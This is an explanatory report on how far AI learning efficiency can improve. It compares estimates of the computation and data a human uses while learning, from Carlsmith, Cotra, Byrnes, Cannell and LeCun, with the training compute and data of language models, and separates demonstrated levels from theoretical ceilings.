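# Upper Bounds on Learning Efficiency from the Human Brain and Ideal Learners

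## What learning efficiency is and what it means to bound it

Learning efficiency is how much skill a learner gains from the resources it uses to learn. For an artificial intelligence (AI) system, these are mainly computation and data, and AI systems have gained more skill from the same computation each year. Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on how long this can continue, because better learning methods make systems more capable even without additional chips. Evidence on where the improvement must stop comes from estimates of what a human uses to learn, measurements of how predictable language is, the mathematical theory of ideal learners, and proofs that certain methods cannot learn certain things without large amounts of data or computation.

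### Training, loss and computation

Most of the systems in question are large language models. Such a model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. It takes in text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and at each point in the text it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To train the model, a program runs it over a large body of text, compares the probabilities with the token that follows, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable.

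Training aims to lower a model's loss, which is its average surprise at the tokens that actually occur. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token, so a token given a probability of 1/2 carries one bit of surprise, and a token given 1/8 carries three. A model with a low loss can also compress text well, since a good code uses few bits for probable tokens. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes loss in these terms in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He points out that the loss from pretraining, the first stage of training, does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for success. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ a good deal in skill, so any comparison of efficiency has to specify whether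 it holds loss or skill constant.

Computation is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, and running the trained model takes about two. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Numbers this large are easier to count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten and 3 OOMs is a factor of 1,000.

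Scaling laws are another reason to count in factors. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) summarizes experiments showing that loss falls predictably as developers increase model size, data and compute. The loss follows a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so each further cut of, say, 5% in the loss multiplies the compute required by the same factor.

### Compute efficiency, sample efficiency and running cost

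Compute efficiency is how little training compute a learner needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Sample efficiency is how little data it needs to get there. The cost of running the finished model is a separate matter again, and a learner can do well on one of these and badly on the others. Suppose that three imaginary models all end up with the same loss:

| Model | Parameters | Distinct training tokens | Passes over the text | Training compute | Running cost per token |
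|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 1 | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 2 × 10^10 FLOP |
| B | 100 billion | 100 billion | 10 | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 2 × 10^11 FLOP |
| C | 2 billion | 20 trillion | 1 | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 4 × 10^9 FLOP |

Model A has the best compute efficiency. Model B uses a tenth as much text as A, so its sample efficiency is far better, but it uses ten times as much computation. Model C appears inefficient in both text and computation, but it costs a fifth as much to run as A.

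Commercial developers deliberately build models like C. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimate that frontier models are up to 100 times "overtrained" relative to the balance of model size and data that makes the best use of training compute. Developers accept this because a smaller model saves compute later, in reinforcement learning and in serving customers. A commercial model's training compute therefore overstates what current methods need, which inflates the gap when it is compared with a human brain or a theoretical bound.

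Confusion between training and running costs also affects estimates of progress. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) discusses three well-known figures, all close to a threefold or fourfold gain per year. Two concern training and the third concerns the price of running a model of given quality, although their similarity makes them look like independent confirmation of one another. Byrnes thinks this price has fallen mostly through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one.

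Distillation also makes it harder to account for training. DistilBERT, an early example discussed in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it imitated for about 3% of the training compute. This is a thirtyfold gain in efficiency only if we ignore the compute used to train the imitated model. The same question of what to count applies to humans, who learn from teachers and start life with whatever evolution has built into them.

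### Effective compute and the recent pace

Researchers measure the effects of better methods and more chips on one scale, called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. If a new method matches the old results with a tenth of the computation, a run of 10^25 FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP. Software headroom is the number of orders of magnitude by which better algorithms and data could still increase effective compute with the hardware held fixed. Data counts as software here because better training text can save computation just as a better algorithm can.

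The multiplication hides the fact that the size of an efficiency gain depends on the scale at which it is measured. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10^25. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the gain is a little over threefold. Suppose the company also trains a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold. Both figures are correct for their scale, because many improvements help more in larger runs.

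This effect can be very large in practice. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's account of one set of experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Naively extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, but nobody has trained an LSTM at anything near that scale. An estimate of many OOMs of headroom is hypothetical in the same way, because it depends on how much computation today's methods would need to match a learner that does not exist yet, and no amount may be enough.

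With that caution, the recent pace has been fast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single capability scale by fitting their scores on 38 benchmarks together. It uses three model families, each trained with a single recipe, to estimate how much capability rises with training compute alone, and attributes the rest of the rise at the frontier to better methods and data. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability has been falling about sixfold a year. The estimated effect of compute varies widely among the three families, so the plausible range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. Epoch AI's best guess, which tries to include reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

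A sixfold improvement each year is nearly 0.8 OOMs a year. At that rate, 3 OOMs of headroom would last about four years and 10 OOMs about thirteen, so forecasts depend heavily on whether the true figure is nearer 3 or 10.

More recent statements from the laboratories point to a pace at least as fast. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his essay. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all consume it, so one training run uses only part of the compute needed to develop a new model. Cotra and Denain (2026)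 calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, though broader measures of capability do not show a matching acceleration.

It is less clear how much of this comes from invention. An earlier estimate put the total gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed the key innovations of that period one at a time in small training runs. These innovations accounted for less than a factor of 10, and others they surveyed added less than another factor of 10. Much of the remainder comes from innovations whose benefit grows with scale. Patel and Han trained small models with each year's public recipes and datasets, and found a 12-fold gain from data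 and a 3.7-fold gain from model design between 2019 and 2025. Together, these gains amount to less than a doubling per year. Their experiments stopped at 10^19 FLOP and left out everything after pretraining, so the results do not contradict the sixfold figure. But they suggest that part of the sixfold rate depends on ever larger training runs, and that progress might slow if compute stopped growing.

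### Why better use of the chips runs out early

Training runs can become more efficient by using more of each chip's peak FLOP/s, but this share, called utilization, cannot exceed 100%. A company whose runs reach 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5 from perfect engineering, which equals about six months of ordinary progress at sixfold a year. Byrnes similarly notes that quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save time and memory, cannot go below one bit per number. Such improvements can still yield large gains over a careless starting point (Byrnes guesses 20-fold), but they cannot supply a tenfold gain every two years indefinitely.

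These gains are also easy to count twice. Byrnes gives the example of a company that runs at 60% utilization, buys more chips, drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and then works its way back to 60%. The engineers' improvement is real, but anyone who counted the new chips at 60% utilization has already included it. Measuring training compute in FLOP actually performed avoids the problem, because utilization then affects how long a run takes and what it costs, but not the FLOP total.

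A manufacturer can specify a chip's peak number of operations per second, but no comparable specification exists for learning efficiency. It would have to give the fewest operations needed to learn something, such as French or organic chemistry.

### Demonstrated levels and ceilings

What evidence there is on that question takes two forms, and people often call both of them "the limit".

A demonstrated level is an efficiency that some learner has already reached. Suppose that current methods use 10^27 FLOP to learn a skill that another learner acquires with 10^24. Then the skill can be learned with a thousandth of the compute, so headroom is at least 3 OOMs. It could be larger, but the example doesn't show by how much. The human brain is the usual demonstrated level, and a common estimate for a lifetime of human learning is 10^24 FLOP. There is no particular reason to think that evolution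 produced the best possible learner.

A theorem provides a ceiling, an efficiency that no learner of a stated kind can exceed. If mathematicians proved that no such learner could acquire the same skill with less than 10^20 FLOP, headroom for learners of that kind would be at most 7 OOMs. The proof would not show that any learner could get close to that limit. Together, the two results would show that headroom is between 3 and 7 OOMs.

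A demonstrated level depends on a fair comparison, in which both learners reach the same skill and any head start is counted as part of what that learner used. A ceiling depends on its premises, and often mostly on which kind of system it covers. For example, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) calculates a ceiling for computer hardware. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, so a computer can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits per joule. If one FLOP involves about ten erasures, the ceiling is 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, about 6.5 OOMs above today's chips. But the limit applies only to operations that erase information, so a reversible computer, which erases none, could in principle exceed it, as Forethought acknowledges.

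The same essay shows how easily the two kinds of bound can be confused. For software, Forethought starts with the gap between a future model and the brain. It then adds several more OOMs because the brain is not the physical limit, and because it judges that both the data and the algorithms of human learning could be much better. It lists the total among its "estimated limits", beside the figure for chips. But no theorem supports the software figure. Part of it comes from a demonstrated level, and the rest is an informed guess about how far learning could improve beyond that level, so progress might stop well short of the total or continue past it. Forethought does say that its limits might be higher, but a reader who sees only the number in the chart will mistake it for a ceiling.

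The choice of data complicates upper bounds in particular. A theorem may establish how well any learner can do with a given set of examples, whatever its algorithm. But it does not bound what a developer can gain by choosing better examples, which accounted for the larger share of the gain in Patel and Han's experiments.

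## How much computation a human lifetime of learning takes

The estimate of 10^24 FLOP for a lifetime of human learning comes from multiplying the computing speed needed to do everything a brain does, perhaps 10^15 FLOP per second, by thirty years, or about 10^9 seconds.

The length of time adds little uncertainty. Counting only to age 15 would halve the total, a change of 0.3 OOMs. But published estimates of the brain's rate of computation span many OOMs, and the total is proportional to the rate. At 10^13 FLOP/s a lifetime takes 10^22 FLOP, and at 10^17 FLOP/s it takes 10^26. An error in the rate also shifts the estimate of software headroom in the opposite direction. If the brain uses less computation than we thought, it learns more efficiently than we thought, and current methods have further to go to match it.

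The rate of 10^15 FLOP/s comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, given the right software.

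### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith relies most on the "mechanistic method", which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's cells closely enough to reproduce its abilities. The brain has about 10^11 neurons. A neuron fires by sending a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a long fibre to its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. Each spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. If the voltage rises far enough, that neuron fires too.

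The basic arithmetic has three factors:

| | Synapses | Spikes per second at each | FLOP per spike | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10^14 | 0.1 | 1 | 10^13 |
| High | 10^15 | 1 | 100 | 10^17 |

Many older estimates assumed much faster firing, often around 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith prefers the lower rate mainly because spikes use energy. In one analysis he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. One FLOP per spike at each synapse is enough for the simplest model, in which the computer adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The allowance of 100 leaves room for complications, such as the way a spike's effect rises and fades over some milliseconds, for which one researcher allows 40 FLOP.

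The model must also compute when each neuron fires. For all the neurons together, a simple rule of the kind used in artificial networks, applied 100 times a second, takes 10^13 FLOP/s. Eugene Izhikevich's neuron model, which reproduces many of the firing patterns of real cells, takes about 10^15. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which track the flow of ions through the cell membrane, take about 10^17, but Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider them more detailed than necessary.

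Synapses strengthen and weaken with experience, but neuroscientists do not agree on the rule, so Carlsmith estimates how much computation various candidates would take. Simple rules, in which a synapse changes according to the activity on either side of it, take perhaps three to five FLOP per update. He estimates that training a network by gradient descent, the method used for language models, takes roughly twice as much computation as running it. A rule of thumb of six FLOP for training against two for running makes it three times as much. Many of the physical changes involved in learning are also slow. In adult mice, only 3–5% of the small spines that carry synapses appeared or vanished over two weeks. He concludes that 1–100 FLOP per spike probably covers learning as well, which leaves the overall range at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

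The estimate depends heavily on counting only spikes. A simulation that updated every synapse once a millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s before it included any complications. Carlsmith regards the wasted updates as an engineering problem that better hardware could avoid, but he acknowledges that some experts count every update by default.

### The other three methods

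The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up the computation that job requires to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec applied it to the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye. He assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, that each detection takes about 100 calculations, and that each of a million output fibres needs ten detections a second, for a total of 10^9 calculations per second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether we compare neurons, mass or synapses, so he estimated that it performs the equivalent of 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second.

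But the retina does more than Moravec assumed. For instance, it can anticipate motion and signal that an expected stimulus is missing. Neural networks that predict its output in response to natural images need about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole retina, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. Estimates based on the retina therefore differ by up to eight OOMs, even though it is small and unusually well understood.

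Carlsmith also bases an estimate on the visual cortex, which processes signals from the retina. A network called EfficientNet-B2 classifies an image with 10^9 FLOP, and people can recognize about ten images a second, so the network needs 10^10 FLOP/s to match their pace. His middle case assumes that the network does what 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain does, and that truly human-level recognition would take 100 times as much computation. This gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. In the shorter *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he calls his numbers for these two assumptions "very made-up".

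The limit method applies Landauer's limit to the brain's energy supply. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which would be enough for at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit, or about 10^21 if each erased eight. This would be a strict bound only if the brain's operations resembled FLOP, because in theory a physical process can erase very few bits and still require a lot of arithmetic to reproduce. Several physicists and neuroscientists told Carlsmith that the true requirement is far below the limit. He finds their arguments plausible, although they rely more on how inefficiently brain tissue uses energy than on Landauer's principle.

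The communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, judged that the brain is no better at this than a V100, a graphics chip that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. The research group AI Impacts treated each spike crossing a synapse as one step through a network and estimated that the brain makes 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 steps per second. The supercomputers it examined performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step per second, which implies 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith did not check either estimate.

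| Method | Rate (FLOP/s) | Total over 10^9 seconds (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10^13 to 10^17 | 10^22 to 10^26 |
| Functional, Moravec's retina | 10^12 to 10^15 | 10^21 to 10^24 |
| Functional, neural-network retina | 10^16 to 10^20 | 10^25 to 10^29 |
| Functional, visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | 10^22 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Limit | at most 10^21 to 7 × 10^21 | at most 10^30 to 7 × 10^30 |
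| Communication, Christiano | 10^14 or less | 10^23 or less |
| Communication, AI Impacts | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for the task, and puts the chance that it requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. Over thirty years, these rates come to about 10^24 and 10^30 FLOP. The probabilities are his personal judgement. He warns that his interviewees may have leaned towards low figures, and that many of them attributed opinions in the field partly to gut feeling or to the tradition in which researchers had trained.

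### Enough, but not necessarily the least

Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain that a figure like this can suggest how much computation is enough, but not the minimum needed. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge across a river, and the only similar bridge is an old one. If the old bridge is made of brick, you can count its bricks. If it is made of steel, you can try to work out how many bricks would do the same job. Either way, you might conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough, but you would not know whether 20,000 would also be enough, because you have studied one example and not the theoretical limits of bridge-building.

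Even a perfect count of the brain's activity would also yield only a demonstrated level, and the mechanistic method could easily overshoot that. Carlsmith tests this by applying the method to a V100, a chip whose capacity we know. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks 10^9 times a second. Somebody who did not understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick and get 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what the chip can do. Neurons, like transistors, may be too fine a unit to count. Large groups of them often appear to represent the same quantity, perhaps because single neurons are unreliable, and a computer would not need the copies.

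On the other hand, Christiano expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources, so the brain's figure would be close to the minimum for those tasks. A count of cells also does not guarantee a working model. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions. He doubted that a shortage of FLOP/s was the main obstacle.

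### Cotra's lifetime anchor

Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague, used his estimate in a 2020 draft report to forecast when developers would be able to afford to train "transformative" AI. One of the report's starting points, the lifetime anchor, was the computation in a human life from birth to adulthood. According to *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (Byrnes, 2021), she multiplied Carlsmith's distribution of possible rates, centred near 10^15 FLOP/s, by 30 years, which gave a centre of about 10^24 FLOP. She expected machines to learn less efficiently than brains, so she multiplied by a further factor centred on 1,000, which raised the centre to 10^27 FLOP. She then ruled out very low values and combined the rest with projections of spending, chip prices and better algorithms to obtain a probability for each year.

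Cotra had two main reasons for the factor of 1,000. AI models already needed orders of magnitude more data than a person receives in a lifetime. And in a comparison by Christiano, human technology usually took about 1–3 orders of magnitude more energy to run than its natural counterparts, and 3–5 orders of magnitude more to make.

She gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. She estimated that a run of 10^24 FLOP cost about $10 million in 2019. Even with the extra factor, the anchor implied a substantial chance that a company could already have trained transformative AI for less than that year's largest training run cost, though nobody had done so.

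Byrnes objects that the second argument counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith had already translated synapses and spikes into the operations of silicon chips, and whatever silicon loses in imitating neurons is part of his figure. Byrnes illustrates this with energy. On chips that perform 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, 10^15 FLOP/s takes 200 kilowatts, against 20 watts for a brain, which makes the machine 10,000 times worse. It would be a mistake to multiply by another 1,000 on the grounds that machines are generally worse than organisms. (The chips in Forethought's calculation perform about 10^13 FLOP per joule, which would bring the 200 kilowatts down to about 100 watts, but the logic of the objection is the same.)

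Byrnes thinks the factor should eventually be well below 1, because simulating neurons is a roundabout way to run the learning algorithm they carry out. For example, some circuits of perhaps 30 neurons only produce a steady rhythm, and a programmer could replace each one with a sine function. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he also gives the example of a games console from 1990 whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to emulate it perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, although less exact emulators had run the same games on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s.

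All this assumes that the brain uses a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks, and that researchers will find it. Cotra did not assume this, so the two disagree partly because they wanted to estimate different things. Her factor describes how far engineers using roughly current methods might fall short of a brain. It is relevant to a forecast, but an estimate of headroom should leave it out because better software would remove that shortfall.

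### Byrnes's and Cannell's counts

Byrnes also lowers the rate. He prefers a figure of 10^14 synapses to 10^15 because he thinks the higher figure rests on an unexplained number in a talk and a calculation that rounded up several times, and wrongly gives every neuron as many synapses as the large pyramidal cells of the cortex. He also thinks that 0.1 spikes per second is a better average than 1, and that one FLOP per spike is enough. With some allowance for error, this gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. He would then divide by perhaps 100 because programmers could implement the brain's algorithm directly, though he admits he does not justify the size of that factor. He therefore treats 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound, which puts thirty years of learning at 10^23 FLOP or less.

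Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, estimates 10^25 FLOP. He starts with 2 × 10^14 synapses that each carry about one spike per second, or roughly 10^14 events per second. Chips built for today's neural networks process every connection, including the inactive ones, so he estimates that such a chip would need about 10^16 FLOP/s to match the brain. He then multiplies that rate by 10^9 seconds.

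Cannell and Byrnes nearly agree about the biology, so settling the synapse count and firing rate would leave most of the gap between their estimates. Most of it comes from the conversion into FLOP, where Cannell multiplies by 100 to account for how current hardware works and Byrnes would divide by 100 to account for better programming.

Cannell supports his approach with similar counts for animals. He finds about 10^17 operations for a honey bee growing to maturity, 2 × 10^21 for a cat and 2 × 10^22 for a raven, a ranking that roughly matches their intelligence. This is some evidence that lifetime computation matters, but it does little to confirm the human total, because multiplying every figure by 100 would not change the ranking.

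Cannell also disputes Byrnes's low estimate of the computation required. Byrnes argued that a brain's knowledge would fit into about 10 gigabytes (he later raised this to 100), small enough for a home computer. According to Byrnes, Cannell replied that using memories stored so compactly would take extra computation, and that training would need around 1,000 graphics chips for their memory alone.

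### Computation inside single neurons

The total could be much larger if each neuron is itself a complicated computer. Neurons receive most of their input through dendrites, branching fibres that can produce spikes of their own. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues found that an artificial network needed seven layers to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. Carlsmith calculates that running this network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, so 10^11 neurons would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. A lifetime would then take 2 × 10^30 FLOP, more than a million times the usual figure.

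However, the experiment does not establish a minimum, and the researchers thought a smaller network might do as well. When they removed the electrical effects of one type of receptor from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. A system can also be hard to predict without computing anything useful. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to forecast but cannot do a supercomputer's work. The researchers proposed training a living neuron to recognize handwritten digits as a direct test. Success would be strong evidence for the high figure.

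Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy at the time, suggested an argument based on the tree shape of dendrites. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies one nonlinear step that takes 10 FLOP, the total is 1,010 FLOP. If it instead has ten dendritic branches that each add up 100 inputs and apply their own nonlinear step before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120. A tree cannot have more branching points than inputs, so even the extreme case takes about 11 times as much computation as the simple neuron.

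But this reasoning works only if the estimate for a simple neuron already includes every input at every moment. Carlsmith instead counts spikes, which are rare, and he notes that recomputing 100 or 1,000 dendritic branches every millisecond could raise his total by a similar factor. He considers dendrites the largest uncertainty in how much computation it takes to model when neurons fire. The total of 10^24 therefore depends on dendrites being fairly simple, or at least not needing constant updates.

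### Whether "FLOP" describes a brain at all

Brains do not add and multiply floating-point numbers, and some of what they do easily with chemistry may take a lot of arithmetic to reproduce. The estimates can accommodate the first fact because Carlsmith assumes only that a computer with enough FLOP/s could perform the same tasks, however the brain does them. For this reason, he avoids calling any rate "equivalent" to the brain. Similarly, we can work out how many bricks would be enough to carry the same traffic as a steel bridge, even though it is unclear how many bricks would be equivalent to the bridge.

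The second fact could raise the answer, but only if a computer has to copy the chemistry to get the same result. High precision is probably unnecessary. Most estimates of what a synapse stores are around five bits or fewer, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit operations would be adequate, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits.

A FLOP count leaves out other resources, such as memory and the speed of access to it. Carlsmith assumes the computer has as much of both as the calculation can use. A real computer capable of 10^15 FLOP/s might spend much of its time waiting for data, so even a correct lifetime total could understate what a machine would need.

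### How much of the activity is learning

The lifetime figure counts all brain activity, including activity that may not seem like learning, such as controlling digestion or tying shoes. Training compute for AI systems is counted in the same way. About a third of it goes to running the model, and the rest to working out how to change it. A brain also has to perceive and act to have anything to learn from.

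Counting only the changes to synapses would give a smaller number, but nobody knows how much smaller. Carlsmith cites an estimate that ordinary signalling uses more than half of the energy in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. If computation is roughly proportional to energy use, learning accounts for less than half of the computation. Because many learning processes are slow, he thinks their share might be negligible compared with that of signalling.

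The estimate could also exclude parts of the brain that do not contribute to the skills in question. The cerebellum holds about 80% of all neurons, and a few people born without one have reportedly suffered little loss of intelligence, though other researchers dispute these reports. But it accounts for only about 10% of the brain's mass and less than 10% of its energy use, so excluding it would lower the estimate by far less than 80%. Byrnes guesses that excluding smell and other functions irrelevant to an AI system would roughly halve the estimate. He also considers thirty years excessive, because the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults and did not spend every minute of those years learning. Together, these two corrections lower 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^23, which is a small change compared with the four orders of magnitude of uncertainty in the mechanistic estimate of the rate.

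The remaining computation covers everything a person learns by adulthood, from walking to algebra, on top of whatever evolution built in. It cannot be divided into separate amounts for French and organic chemistry, because the same brain activity contributes to many kinds of learning at once.

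## How much data a human learner receives

A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while developers train a current language model on about 10 trillion, roughly 100,000 times as many. But a child's eyes may send the brain as many bytes in four years as the model's whole training text contains. The human example therefore suggests that machines could learn from about 100,000 times less data if we count words, but it suggests no room for improvement if we count bytes.

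### Words

The best counts of the words children hear come from small recorders that children wear in a pocket. Between 2006 and 2009, researchers used them to record children aged 2 to 48 months in 329 English-speaking families around Denver, usually once a month. Software picked out the adult speech in 3,213 twelve-hour recordings and estimated the number of words. The average was about 12,700 a day, and it did not change with the child's age after the first few months.

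At that rate, a child hears 4.6 million words a year and 60 million by age 13. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the same recordings to between 100 million and 1 billion. The lower figure is plausible because the 60 million excludes the rest of the day, other children, television and reading. An hour of reading a day at 250 words a minute adds 15,000 words, more than the child hears from adults at home. The upper figure is hard to believe, because a billion words in 13 years is 210,000 a day, or 22 hours of speech at a narrator's comfortable pace of 160 words a minute.

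Among 84 two-year-olds in *Growing Up in a Digital World*, daily adult word counts ranged from about 4,200 to 34,400. At those rates, the totals over 13 years would be 20 million and 163 million. Lifetime totals probably differ less between families, because one day's count may not be typical of a household. In the Denver families, word counts from recordings a month apart had a correlation of only 0.44.

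An older and more famous estimate, by the psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley, put the gap between poor and professional families at 30 million words by age four. They projected it from one-hour visits to 42 families, often in the early evening, when people talk most. In the Denver recordings, the gap between children whose mothers had a college degree and those whose mothers had the least education was about 4 million words. A gap of 30 million words appeared only between the top and bottom 2% of families.

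Even an eightfold difference between children is less than one OOM, so it hardly affects the comparison with machines. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a recent language model, reports a training set of about 12.5 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, this is about 9 trillion words, or nearly 5 OOMs more than 100 million. Even a child who heard a billion words would receive about 4 OOMs fewer words than the model.

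Part of this gap has little to do with learning ability. Commercial developers deliberately overtrain their models. The Motif 3 corpus also covers more languages, technical subjects and computer code than any 13-year-old knows. Models trained on about as many words as a child encounters offer a fairer comparison.

The word count may also include speech that teaches a child little. In a study of 29 Spanish-learning infants, those who heard more speech addressed to them had larger vocabularies, but the amount they overheard made no detectable difference. If overheard speech teaches little, the gap is wider than 5 OOMs. In the Denver data, the number of adult words explained at most 8% of the variation in children's language scores. This suggests most of these children heard enough for ordinary development, although a noisy measure would also produce a weak correlation.

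### Bytes from the eyes

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that word counts leave out most of a child's data. The slides for his lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) estimate that a child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres in total, each carrying 10 bytes per second, so they deliver 20 megabytes a second, or 1.1 × 10^15 bytes over those hours. A language model trained on 10 trillion tokens, stored at two bytes each, receives 2 × 10^13 bytes. By these figures, the child has received about 50 times as much data as the model.

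By 2026 LeCun was using different numbers. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he told a conference in Paris that all the text on the internet comes to about 10^14 bytes and that a four-year-old has taken in about as much through vision. His new estimate for the child is a tenth of his earlier one and corresponds to about one byte per fibre per second.

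Both rates have some support. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, calculate that a million fibres firing 50 times a second, with about 2 bits per spike, could carry 100 million bits per second from each eye. This is close to LeCun's first figure, but it is a maximum, since only particularly strong stimuli make the cells fire that fast. *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006) gives a lower rate, based on the spikes of cells in guinea pig retinas. According to Live Science, the guinea pig retina's 100,000 output cells send about 875,000 bits per second, and a human retina, with ten times as many output cells, would send roughly 10 million, or about one byte per second for each fibre.

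Other estimates are much lower, and the total also depends on where along the visual pathway we measure. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, estimates that 10^6 bits per second leave the retina and 10^4 reach the main input layer of the visual cortex. The table multiplies each rate by LeCun's 16,000 hours and compares the total with Motif 3's training text, which takes up 2.5 × 10^13 bytes at two bytes per token. All totals are for both eyes, and we treat the review's two rates as already including both.

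| Place and source | Bits per second | Bytes by age four | Multiple of Motif 3's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-sensitive cone cells, Zheng and Meister | 3 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^16 | 900 |
| Optic nerves, maximum, Zheng and Meister | 2 × 10^8 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 60 |
| Optic nerves, LeCun in 2024 | 1.6 × 10^8 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 50 |
| Optic nerves, *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* | 2 × 10^7 | 1.4 × 10^14 | 6 |
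| Optic nerves, *The restless brain* | 10^6 | 7 × 10^12 | 0.3 |
| Input to visual cortex, *The restless brain* | 10^4 | 7 × 10^10 | 0.003 |

LeCun's argument gives no reason to measure a child's visual data at the optic nerve in particular. The child receives far more data than the language model if we measure at the cones, and far less if we measure at the cortex.

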